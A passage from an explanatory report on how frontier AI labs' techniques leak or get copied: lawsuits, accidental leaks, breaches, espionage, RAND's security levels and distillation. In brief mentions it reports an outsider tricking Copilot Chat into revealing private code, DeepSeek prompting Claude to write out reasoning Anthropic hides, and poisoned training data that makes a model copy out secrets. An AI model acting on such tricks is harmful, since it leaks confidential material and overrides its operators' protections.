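Lin ruled that xAI had not adequately alleged that Li disclosed a secret in the presentation, that OpenAI induced him to disclose one, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, she wrote, and a contrary ruling could make them liable whenever they asked. At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation. She concluded that another attempt would be "futile".

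A lab can therefore ask candidates in general terms what they have worked on, and may pick up useful hints without breaking the law. It would take a much greater risk by asking for a specific secret or by continuing to use information it knew was confidential.

Dismissal with prejudice means that xAI cannot bring the same claims again, though it can appeal. On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked Lin the same day to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. OpenAI must show that xAI sued in bad faith to get the money, which is much harder than showing that xAI was wrong. No ruling on the appeal or the costs had been reported by early December.

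### The separate case against Li

The June ruling did not clear Li, because Li was not a defendant in that case. In February, Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees". The court that issued the temporary order also found that xAI was likely to succeed against Li. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's case against Li was still active in June.

xAI could win by showing that Li improperly took its code, whatever OpenAI knew or did. Such a verdict would establish that a secret left xAI, but not that a rival received it.

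### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Prosecutors had a similar advantage in the criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. They had to prove that Ding stole trade secrets for someone else's benefit, but not that anyone had built anything with them.

Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He downloaded more in December 2023, shortly before resigning. He still had access to Google's systems then, 19 months after the first upload, so the company had probably not discovered the earlier copying.

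The files were mainly about the machines Google uses to train its models. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that they included hardware blueprints for Google's AI chips and the software that runs large training jobs in its data centres. Such know-how can make training much cheaper, but it doesn't show how to design a better model. It is also hard to transfer, because someone with the full set of documents would still have to get the chips manufactured or adapt the software to different chips.

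Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large AI models. Business Today (2026) reported that prosecutors had documents indicating plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform for use in China. The published accounts of the case mention no working platform or model.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

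The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. (Business Today gives the fine as $25,000.)

### Apple against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI over secrets about consumer devices, a business OpenAI had entered by buying a start-up founded by former Apple executives. Apple has to prove the same things as xAI, although its case isn't about training models.

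Apple's allegations are more specific about OpenAI's own conduct. *Apple sues OpenAI, former employees over alleged intellectual property theft* (Deutscher, 2026) reports Apple's allegations that OpenAI told job candidates to bring blueprints and prototypes to interviews, and that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who previously spent 24 years at Apple, gave recruits information about Apple's security procedures. Apple also accuses Chang Liu, an engineer who moved to OpenAI, of keeping a work laptop and using it to download dozens of files about future products.

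These claims remain allegations, but if Apple can support them, it will have the evidence of the new employer's own conduct that Lin found missing from xAI's case. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for dismissal in August, arguing that Apple had not shown that it owned a protectable secret or plausibly alleged misappropriation.

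On 13 October a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly, calling Apple's worries about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. A day later, OpenAI made a similar accusation, alleging that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file its own claims. By early December, no decision on OpenAI's request for dismissal had been reported.

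### How a lab could prove that a rival used its technique

Some copied products contain evidence of the copying. In a 2015 case, the design-software company Autodesk alleged that a competitor's program had the same oddities and bugs as its own, and that these could only have come from copied code. The judge let the case continue.

A lab that steals a training technique uses it to train its own model on its own data, so the resulting model need not share any distinctive traits with the original. Even the people who built a model often can't tell which part of its training produced a given ability. Beck Reed Riden therefore suggests looking for indirect signs, such as patent applications on closely related technology or implausibly fast development.

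In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, the judge accepted a competitor's fast progress as evidence of copying. WeRide accused former executives of copying its code and starting a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert thought nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar at the front centre of the car's roof, as WeRide did, while most companies put it elsewhere. The expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The judge found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial.

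Speed is much weaker evidence of misappropriation when the defendant is a frontier lab. OpenAI matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks and DeepSeek matched o1-preview within months, both apparently by building on their own earlier work. A defendant can plausibly cite such examples to argue that it would have reached the same result without the secret. WeRide's argument would work better against a small company that suddenly matched the leaders without the staff, experiments or compute to explain it.

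### What court records can and can't establish

No court in these cases has found that a stolen technique helped a rival build a frontier model. xAI alleged this without supporting facts, Ding's company appears to have had only plans, and Apple's case is about devices. *WeRide* comes closest, but it concerned copied driving software, and the judge had to decide only whether WeRide was likely to win. Less prominent suits may include an exception, especially any that the parties settled privately.

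This is only weak evidence that such transfers are rare. xAI lost before it could test its claims against OpenAI's records. The cases also mostly involve copying files, which leaves evidence, so techniques that a recruit can carry in memory are the least likely to appear in court. A lab that suspects theft may still not sue, because it would have to describe its secret in enough detail for the rival to respond and might have to disclose its own records.

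The records are more reliable for narrower facts. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had offered Li a job and that Li never joined, and OpenAI's emails establish the dates of the offer. Such details could show when a technique reached a rival, if a case gets far enough for the plaintiff to obtain engineering logs.

A final judgment may come too late to protect a private edge. Lin's last ruling came 264 days after xAI sued OpenAI, long enough for rivals to reproduce many techniques independently. The temporary order against Li took effect much sooner and kept him out of OpenAI, but xAI could get that order only because it had noticed the copying.

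## Talk, accidents, suppliers and spies: leaks and RAND's framework against them

Trade-secret lawsuits mostly expose people who copied files before changing jobs. A technique can also leak without anyone changing jobs. A researcher may talk to a friend at another lab, a colleague may publish the wrong file, hackers may break into a supplier, or a spy may plant a microphone. The evidence on these routes is patchy because they seldom leave a court record, and one of the best studies of talk between rivals covers the steel industry rather than AI.

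### Why rival steelmakers shared know-how

In the 1980s about 40 American companies ran minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. Many competed directly, but von Hippel found in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) that their engineers gave each other technical help that their employers regarded as secret.

Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest companies and at six others picked at random. All ten reported trading know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct rivals. Some firms had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. He could not check these reports, but the firms independently described very similar habits. He added an eleventh company, Quanex, because others in the industry had named it as an exception, and it did refuse to trade.

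A trade usually began when an engineer with a problem called someone at another firm, often a person they had met at a conference. If that person judged the answer useful but not vital to their own employer, they gave it and expected help in return some day. Nobody kept a record of these favours, but firms offered valuable know-how only to people who could return them.

Von Hippel explained this with a model in which two firms each have one secret. R is what a firm earns from know-how that its rival also has, and ΔR is the extra it earns if the rival doesn't have it. If both firms share, each can use both secrets and earns 2R. If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR. Both therefore earn more by sharing whenever R is larger than ΔR. The table shows what one firm earns if R is 10.

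| | Small improvement (ΔR = 4) | Major advance (ΔR = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | 14 | 25 |
| Only the rival shares | 24 | 35 |
| Only this firm shares | 10 | 10 |

With a small improvement, a firm does best in a single exchange by taking the rival's secret and giving nothing back. But the rival will then stop helping, so over many exchanges the firm does better by sharing, which gives it a payoff of 20 each time instead of 14. With a major advance, both firms do better by keeping quiet.

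Most of the know-how that engineers traded was minor, and a competent engineer could have worked it out with enough time and money. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's team that they also shared freely, except when firms were about to compete for an important government contract. Rivals then had too little time to solve a problem independently, so exclusive knowledge was worth more. The engineers started sharing again after the government awarded the contract.

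Engineers sometimes misjudged what a secret was worth. One minimill company could roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. The company kept the method secret for several years, but then its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining it to a competitor at an industry meeting.

### Talk between AI researchers

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers in this way, so the evidence is scattered remarks. For example, developers told Ben Cottier about unpublished models, Soumith Chintala commented on GPT-4's design, and Scott Aaronson commented on the labs' mathematical results. These remarks suggest that news travels between labs, but only Chintala's is about how a lab built a model.

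Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants in RAND's May 2025 workshop thought even a major technique could leak in a casual conversation at a party. The researchers' scheme for analysing the discussions gives a 30-minute call as an example of how someone could share such an idea. The participants were judging what could happen rather than describing actual leaks, and only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research.

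If von Hippel's model applies to AI labs, researchers should be willing to trade small fixes, such as one for a fault that crashes training runs, but keep quiet about something like the method behind o1. But the model assumes that people recognise what is valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer wants to protect. Spies can exploit this through elicitation, steering an apparently innocent conversation towards what they want to know.

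A researcher's interests can also differ from the lab's. Von Hippel noted that engineers who help people at competing firms may improve their chances of getting a job there, though firms don't want to hire someone who gives away an employer's vital secrets.

### Claude Code's source code

On 31 March 2026, five days after the press revealed the existence of Claude Mythos, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a platform for sharing software, and normally uploads only the finished version that computers run. Dawn's *Anthropic releases part of AI tool source code in ‘error’* (2026) reported that this update also included an internal file pointing to an archive of the original code. The archive held nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines.

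Security researcher Chaofan Shou drew attention to the archive online. Someone put a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub, and other users copied it thousands of times, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Any rival that wanted the code could easily have obtained it.

The leak exposed Claude Code's harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do, but did not include any Claude model's weights. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, not the model. The code also revealed unreleased features, including KAIROS, which would keep the tool running around the clock, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Source Code Leaked Again*.

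RAND counts harnesses among algorithmic insights, so Anthropic had lost control of a real technique. A harness can matter a great deal. In Booz Allen's later tests, a small Claude model with a good harness hacked about as well as Mythos.

Still, rivals probably learned less than the size of the leak suggests. Claude Code was already on sale, so they could watch how it behaved. Nolan reported that an early version had exposed its source code in the same way in February 2025, before Anthropic took it down. But rivals could not have studied the unreleased features by using the product.

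No public evidence shows that a rival lab gained from the leak. A competitor that copied the code would risk a lawsuit, but borrowing only an idea would leave little trace.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce and judge training material for AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early April 2026 the company confirmed a breach, and The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that the same attack had affected thousands of other firms.

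The attackers reached Mercor through other companies' software. On 19 March they compromised Trivy, a tool that checks programs for security flaws. On 24 March they used it to get into LiteLLM, a free program for connecting software to AI models, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Mercor used LiteLLM, so the labs' material could have been at risk even if the labs had made no mistakes.

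On 30 March a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, personal details of job candidates and videos of interviews with experts. Someone was reportedly offering the data for $1 million without exclusive rights, so several buyers could have had it. According to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the asking price was about 16 hours of contractor pay.

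It is unclear how much of this was true. The samples Lapsus$ posted referred to internal messages and included two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor declined to say whether the incident was connected to the group's claims or whether anyone had taken customers' data.

Training data can reveal a lab's techniques. If the files contained a lab's instructions to its experts, with sample problems and the rules for grading answers, a rival could learn which skills the lab was training and how it rewarded good answers in fields where a program cannot check them. OpenAI left out this kind of information, the choice of problems and the scoring, when it announced o1.

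No rival lab is publicly known to have bought or used the data. The clearest consequence was that Mercor lost its business with Meta, as *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports. But by July Mercor was telling investors that it could raise money at twice its October 2025 valuation.

### Spies

Someone listening through a hidden microphone could steal a technique much more easily than a model, because people can explain a technique in conversation. DeepSeek's formula for scoring a group of answers, for example, can be stated in one sentence. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, as the leaked account claimed, its weights would fill about 3.6 terabytes at two bytes each, far too much to read aloud.

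Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the danger with cases from outside AI. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence didn't find until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. A spy may not even need to get inside, since in 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered speech from high-speed video of a bag of chips, which vibrated slightly as people talked near it.

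There is much less public information about spying on frontier labs. The hacker who entered OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 obtained information about its model designs, but nothing shows that the information reached a rival. In 2025 OpenAI tightened its security after claims that Chinese rivals had targeted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Some of those claims were about distillation, which needs no access to a lab's internal systems.

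Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argued that labs should already have started protecting "algorithmic secrets", and that protecting weights would take years of preparation. Its warning about what a determined government would do isn't evidence that any government has done it. But spies try to leave no evidence, and the device in Moscow worked for years before anyone found it, so the lack of known cases in AI doesn't mean there have been none.

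### The 44 attack routes

RAND's report on algorithmic insights gives a non-exhaustive list of ways an attacker might obtain a technique and describes what it would take to stop them. The report drew on 20 experts, most of them security specialists. Ten attended the workshop in San Francisco, and the other ten contributed remotely. Eight of the 20 also gave longer interviews.

The list has 44 routes. RAND took 38 of them from an earlier report on protecting model weights and added six that matter more for techniques:

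- former employees
- elicitation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- training data that an attacker has altered so that a model will later copy out secrets

The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each route was feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a government with $1 billion. The researchers combined these answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score means the experts widely agreed that an attack could work. It doesn't measure how often anyone tries it.

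The experts rated human routes, such as bribery and elicitation, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered software. The incidents of March 2026, ten months after the workshop, fit this judgement. Anthropic's leak came from a packaging mistake and Mercor's from tampered software. But outsiders are more likely to notice careless leaks than other kinds, so careless leaks may be overrepresented among the known cases.

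An AI coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest code from a secret project to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that an outsider could trick GitHub's Copilot Chat into revealing code from private projects.

### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

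| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's budget | Examples of what the lab adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Stronger log-ins, encrypted disks, intrusion alarms |
| 2 | A capable professional working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten experienced hackers working for months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
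| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year with a state's help | Up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, soundproof rooms, travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 leading experts working for years with a state's help | Up to $1 billion | Secret work only at approved sites, staff with security clearance, possibly housing on site |

The central defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 each compartment has a code name, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. At level 4 encryption keeps the compartments apart, and at level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

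Limiting how many researchers know each technique makes it less likely to leak. Suppose 100 researchers all know the same five techniques, and each has a 1% chance of leaking what they know in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that any one technique leaks that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the lab instead splits them into five groups of 20, and each group knows only its own technique, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The chance that at least one researcher leaks something is still about 63%, but each leak gives away one technique instead of five.

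Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and many labs may already have reached them. Level 3 is more burdensome, though defence contractors and other regulated companies already work similarly. Level 3 includes freezing outside software at a version the company has checked. A firm that had done this with LiteLLM would probably have avoided installing the altered copy.

At level 4, a researcher could work remotely only from an approved fixed location and would have to report certain personal relationships. The lab would review their social media posts, restrict their foreign travel and bar them from using AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers. At level 5, they could not work on secret techniques from home at all.

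Strict compartments also make it harder to combine ideas. DeepSeek found that its reinforcement learning did little for small general models but worked well on larger ones. A team improving reinforcement learning therefore needs to know a good deal about the underlying model, and at level 5 that information might be in a compartment closed to them. If only one lab adopted such rules, it might also lose researchers to less restrictive competitors, and those researchers would take their knowledge with them.

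The experts disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the highest security levels, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be costly. Some experts from conventional computer security doubted the need for measures such as soundproofing, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against governments.

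RAND takes no position on which techniques a lab should protect and does not estimate how much longer a private edge would last at each security level. Even perfect security would not stop a rival from discovering a technique independently.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a form of compartmentalisation that it calls information tenting. Most public details come from a July 2025 *Financial Times* report, which cited several unnamed people close to the company.

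While OpenAI was developing o1 under the name Strawberry, only employees with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that the restrictions also covered code and data. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* added that the restrictions separated even senior staff from one another according to project.

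Employees said tenting slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One person said of the early system, "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later refined it so that people could learn about only the parts of a project they needed.

By July 2025 OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. These resemble measures from RAND's level 4, while need-to-know sharing begins at level 2. A few measures reported in the press are not enough to place the company on the scale, because each level requires a full set of protections.

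Press accounts differ on why OpenAI made these changes. OODA Loop reported that the tightening began in 2024 and accelerated after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any one incident.

### Did tenting lengthen OpenAI's lead?

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, so tenting did not give OpenAI a long lead after release. But by then OpenAI had announced its general approach and let the public use the model, so tenting could protect only what was still secret.

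The months before the release are a better test. Pachocki dated OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, and no rival is known to have had an equivalent before September 2024. During those 14 months or so, reporters learned the project's code names and some of its aims, so people with inside knowledge were talking. The recipe apparently did not leak, and outsiders were still trying tree search after o1-preview appeared.

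This is what one would expect if tenting worked, but rivals might also have been slow because they didn't take the rumours seriously or lacked good enough base models. Exactly when the tenting began is also unclear. The published accounts place it during o1's development in 2024, so it may not have covered the early experiments.

Tenting could not have stopped DeepSeek's own research, which had produced R1's main algorithm before o1-preview came out. It also would not prevent distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing.

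The "everything or nothing" version also offered weak protection against rivals hiring staff away. It reduced the number of people who knew about o1, but anyone with access could learn enough to take the whole method to another lab. The later version should limit what one departing researcher can reveal, but it requires deciding much more carefully who needs to know what.

Secrecy also slows the lab that practises it. Suppose a project would take 12 months with open discussion inside the company and 14 with tenting. Tenting then lengthens the lab's lead only if it delays rivals by more than two months. OpenAI might be able to estimate its own delay, but to know its rivals' delay it would have to know what they would have learned without tenting.

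## Copying with a tenth of the compute: which advances are cheap to reproduce

A rival that learns a secret technique still needs chips to use it, and most labs behind the frontier have far fewer than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Many labs that release open-weight models are Chinese, so they face the same shortage.

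In April 2026 Epoch AI considered three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up: inventing better techniques, copying the leaders' techniques, or training its models on the answers of the leaders' models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. A new method that doubles every lab's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

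### Inventing better techniques

A shortage of chips gives a lab a strong reason to save compute. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO and multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the data a model has to store about earlier tokens. A lab with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea ruins one.

Researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works, and AI labs use most of their compute for experiments. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch therefore thinks poorer labs will probably invent new techniques slowly.

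Three famous inventions are a small sample, and they are weak evidence about the many small efficiency gains that DeepSeek has been good at finding. Still, a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute would have to be ten times as inventive to match them.

### Copying the leaders' techniques

Copying an advance takes less compute than inventing it, and it can be quick. A small academic team that knew only the outline of DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch roughly estimates that it took about half as much compute to train.

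Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a lab that understood a new technique on the day of a rival's release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Copying also hasn't freed labs with less compute from doing their own research, since MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

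Rich labs also copy, reading DeepSeek's papers and, if they want, downloading its models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. When a technique spreads in both directions, the compute gap stays much the same.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is different because the benefit goes mostly to the weaker lab. A lab with the best model has nobody better to learn from.

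In strict distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished answers, so they train on those. That can be enough. The Shanghai group roughly matched o1-preview in mathematics by training on tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 75 times as much text. Epoch AI gives these scores. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

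| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A copier who tested only on MATH would therefore overestimate how much of R1's ability distillation had transferred.

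The saving in compute varies just as much. To reach the same score, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary ones on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Savings are smaller in broader comparisons. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

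These examples measure different things (data, parameters and compute), so they don't combine into one number. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

Copiers can get better results than they would by collecting the teacher's answers if they have the student attempt each problem and the teacher grade the attempt, so that the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. When Alibaba tried this on a Qwen3 model, the model scored 74.4% on AIME, compared with 55.0% after training on the teacher's answers. The method used about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning.

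### What distillation leaves out

A student model trained only on a teacher model's answers can't go far beyond the teacher. Huang and colleagues, from the Shanghai group, warned that relying on distillation would limit progress and leave researchers without the skills to overcome that limit.

After training on about 10,750 examples derived from o1's solutions to maths problems, a general Qwen model's score on one test of general answers rose from 77.2 to 87.2. But its score fell from 69.1 to 62.7 on a test of factual accuracy, and from 92 to 86.5 on one safety test.

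A lab also needs to run its own reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well in many settings. The model has to learn from its own trial and error, so the lab must build practice tasks and spend compute on the attempts. Distillation gives the model a good start but doesn't replace this training.

### Anthropic's accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the labs had gone through resellers. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

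The table converts the exchanges into tokens by assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure suggested by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

| Lab | Exchanges | Rough tokens | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
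| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, tool use |

MiniMax's total is more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought that about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distil R1, so these exchanges alone can't explain much of its models' general ability. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a small number of exchanges could be valuable for that because the grades give a training signal for problems that a program can't check.

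Anthropic hides some of Claude's reasoning, as OpenAI does with o1. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek worked around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It watched MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

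Anthropic's account, if accurate, is good evidence that the three labs collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic described its technical evidence but did not publish the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the matter.

### The replies

By 25 February neither Moonshot nor MiniMax had formally responded, according to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. Elon Musk responded by accusing Anthropic of stealing from human programmers first.

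The dispute became diplomatic in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Ji and Pedone reported in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and took first place on a leaderboard for web-page coding. The White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

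Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days when Kimi K3 came out, and joked that training a new frontier model in that time would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Xian's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable, because two weeks is far too short to pretrain such a large model. The argument is weaker against the idea that Moonshot used Fable to refine K3 at the end. Collecting 4 billion tokens in 15 days takes about 3,100 tokens a second, or around 60 conversations at a time if each produces 50 tokens a second. Moonshot would still have had to train on the answers and test the result before launch, which is possible but tight. The argument also doesn't cover older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

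China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named no companies (CSET translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

In September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called it the core of the companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement". The Chinese ministry replied that distillation was a neutral and common technique (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

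The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The think tank CNAS (2026) distinguishes legitimate distillation, such as a developer shrinking its own model, from extraction through unauthorised access. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't refute the charge that labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Comparing models' writing habits offers some independent evidence of which labs train on rivals' output. Researchers look for words and phrases that a model overuses and check which other models share them. By this test, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on the output of OpenAI's models to that of Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI was unsure how much to trust the method, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. Models could also come to write alike because their developers train them on the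 same web pages.

### An unreleased model can't be distilled from outside

Outsiders can't collect a model's answers while a lab keeps it private, so Moonshot could have distilled Fable in the days before its release only if it had some kind of inside or early access.

Distillation therefore doesn't shorten the time a lab holds a model before release. Suppose a lab has a model working in January and releases it in July, and a rival needs two months to collect the model's answers and train on them. The rival matches the model's capability two months after its release, but eight months after the first lab had it working. If the first lab has a better model working by then, the rival can't distill that one until it is released.

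Labs can also cut off distillation partway through. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now look for suspicious patterns of use. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection would not weaken models that are already trained, but a lab that depends on distillation would struggle to make its next one.

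### What is cheap to copy, and what isn't

Techniques that a lab applies after pretraining usually take the least compute to copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small teams, or even individuals, can use fine-tuning, prompting methods and harnesses to get more out of a public model.

| Advance | What a copier mainly has to pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting methods, harnesses, faster ways to run a model | Engineers' time | Low |
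| Fine-tuning recipes | Good examples and a short training run | Low |
| Early reinforcement learning for reasoning | Millions of attempts by a strong base model | Low, given the base model |
| Scaled-up reinforcement learning | Far more attempts, on longer and harder tasks | High |
| A larger pretraining run | Months on a very large cluster | High |
| Techniques that work better at scale | Enough compute to get the benefit | High |

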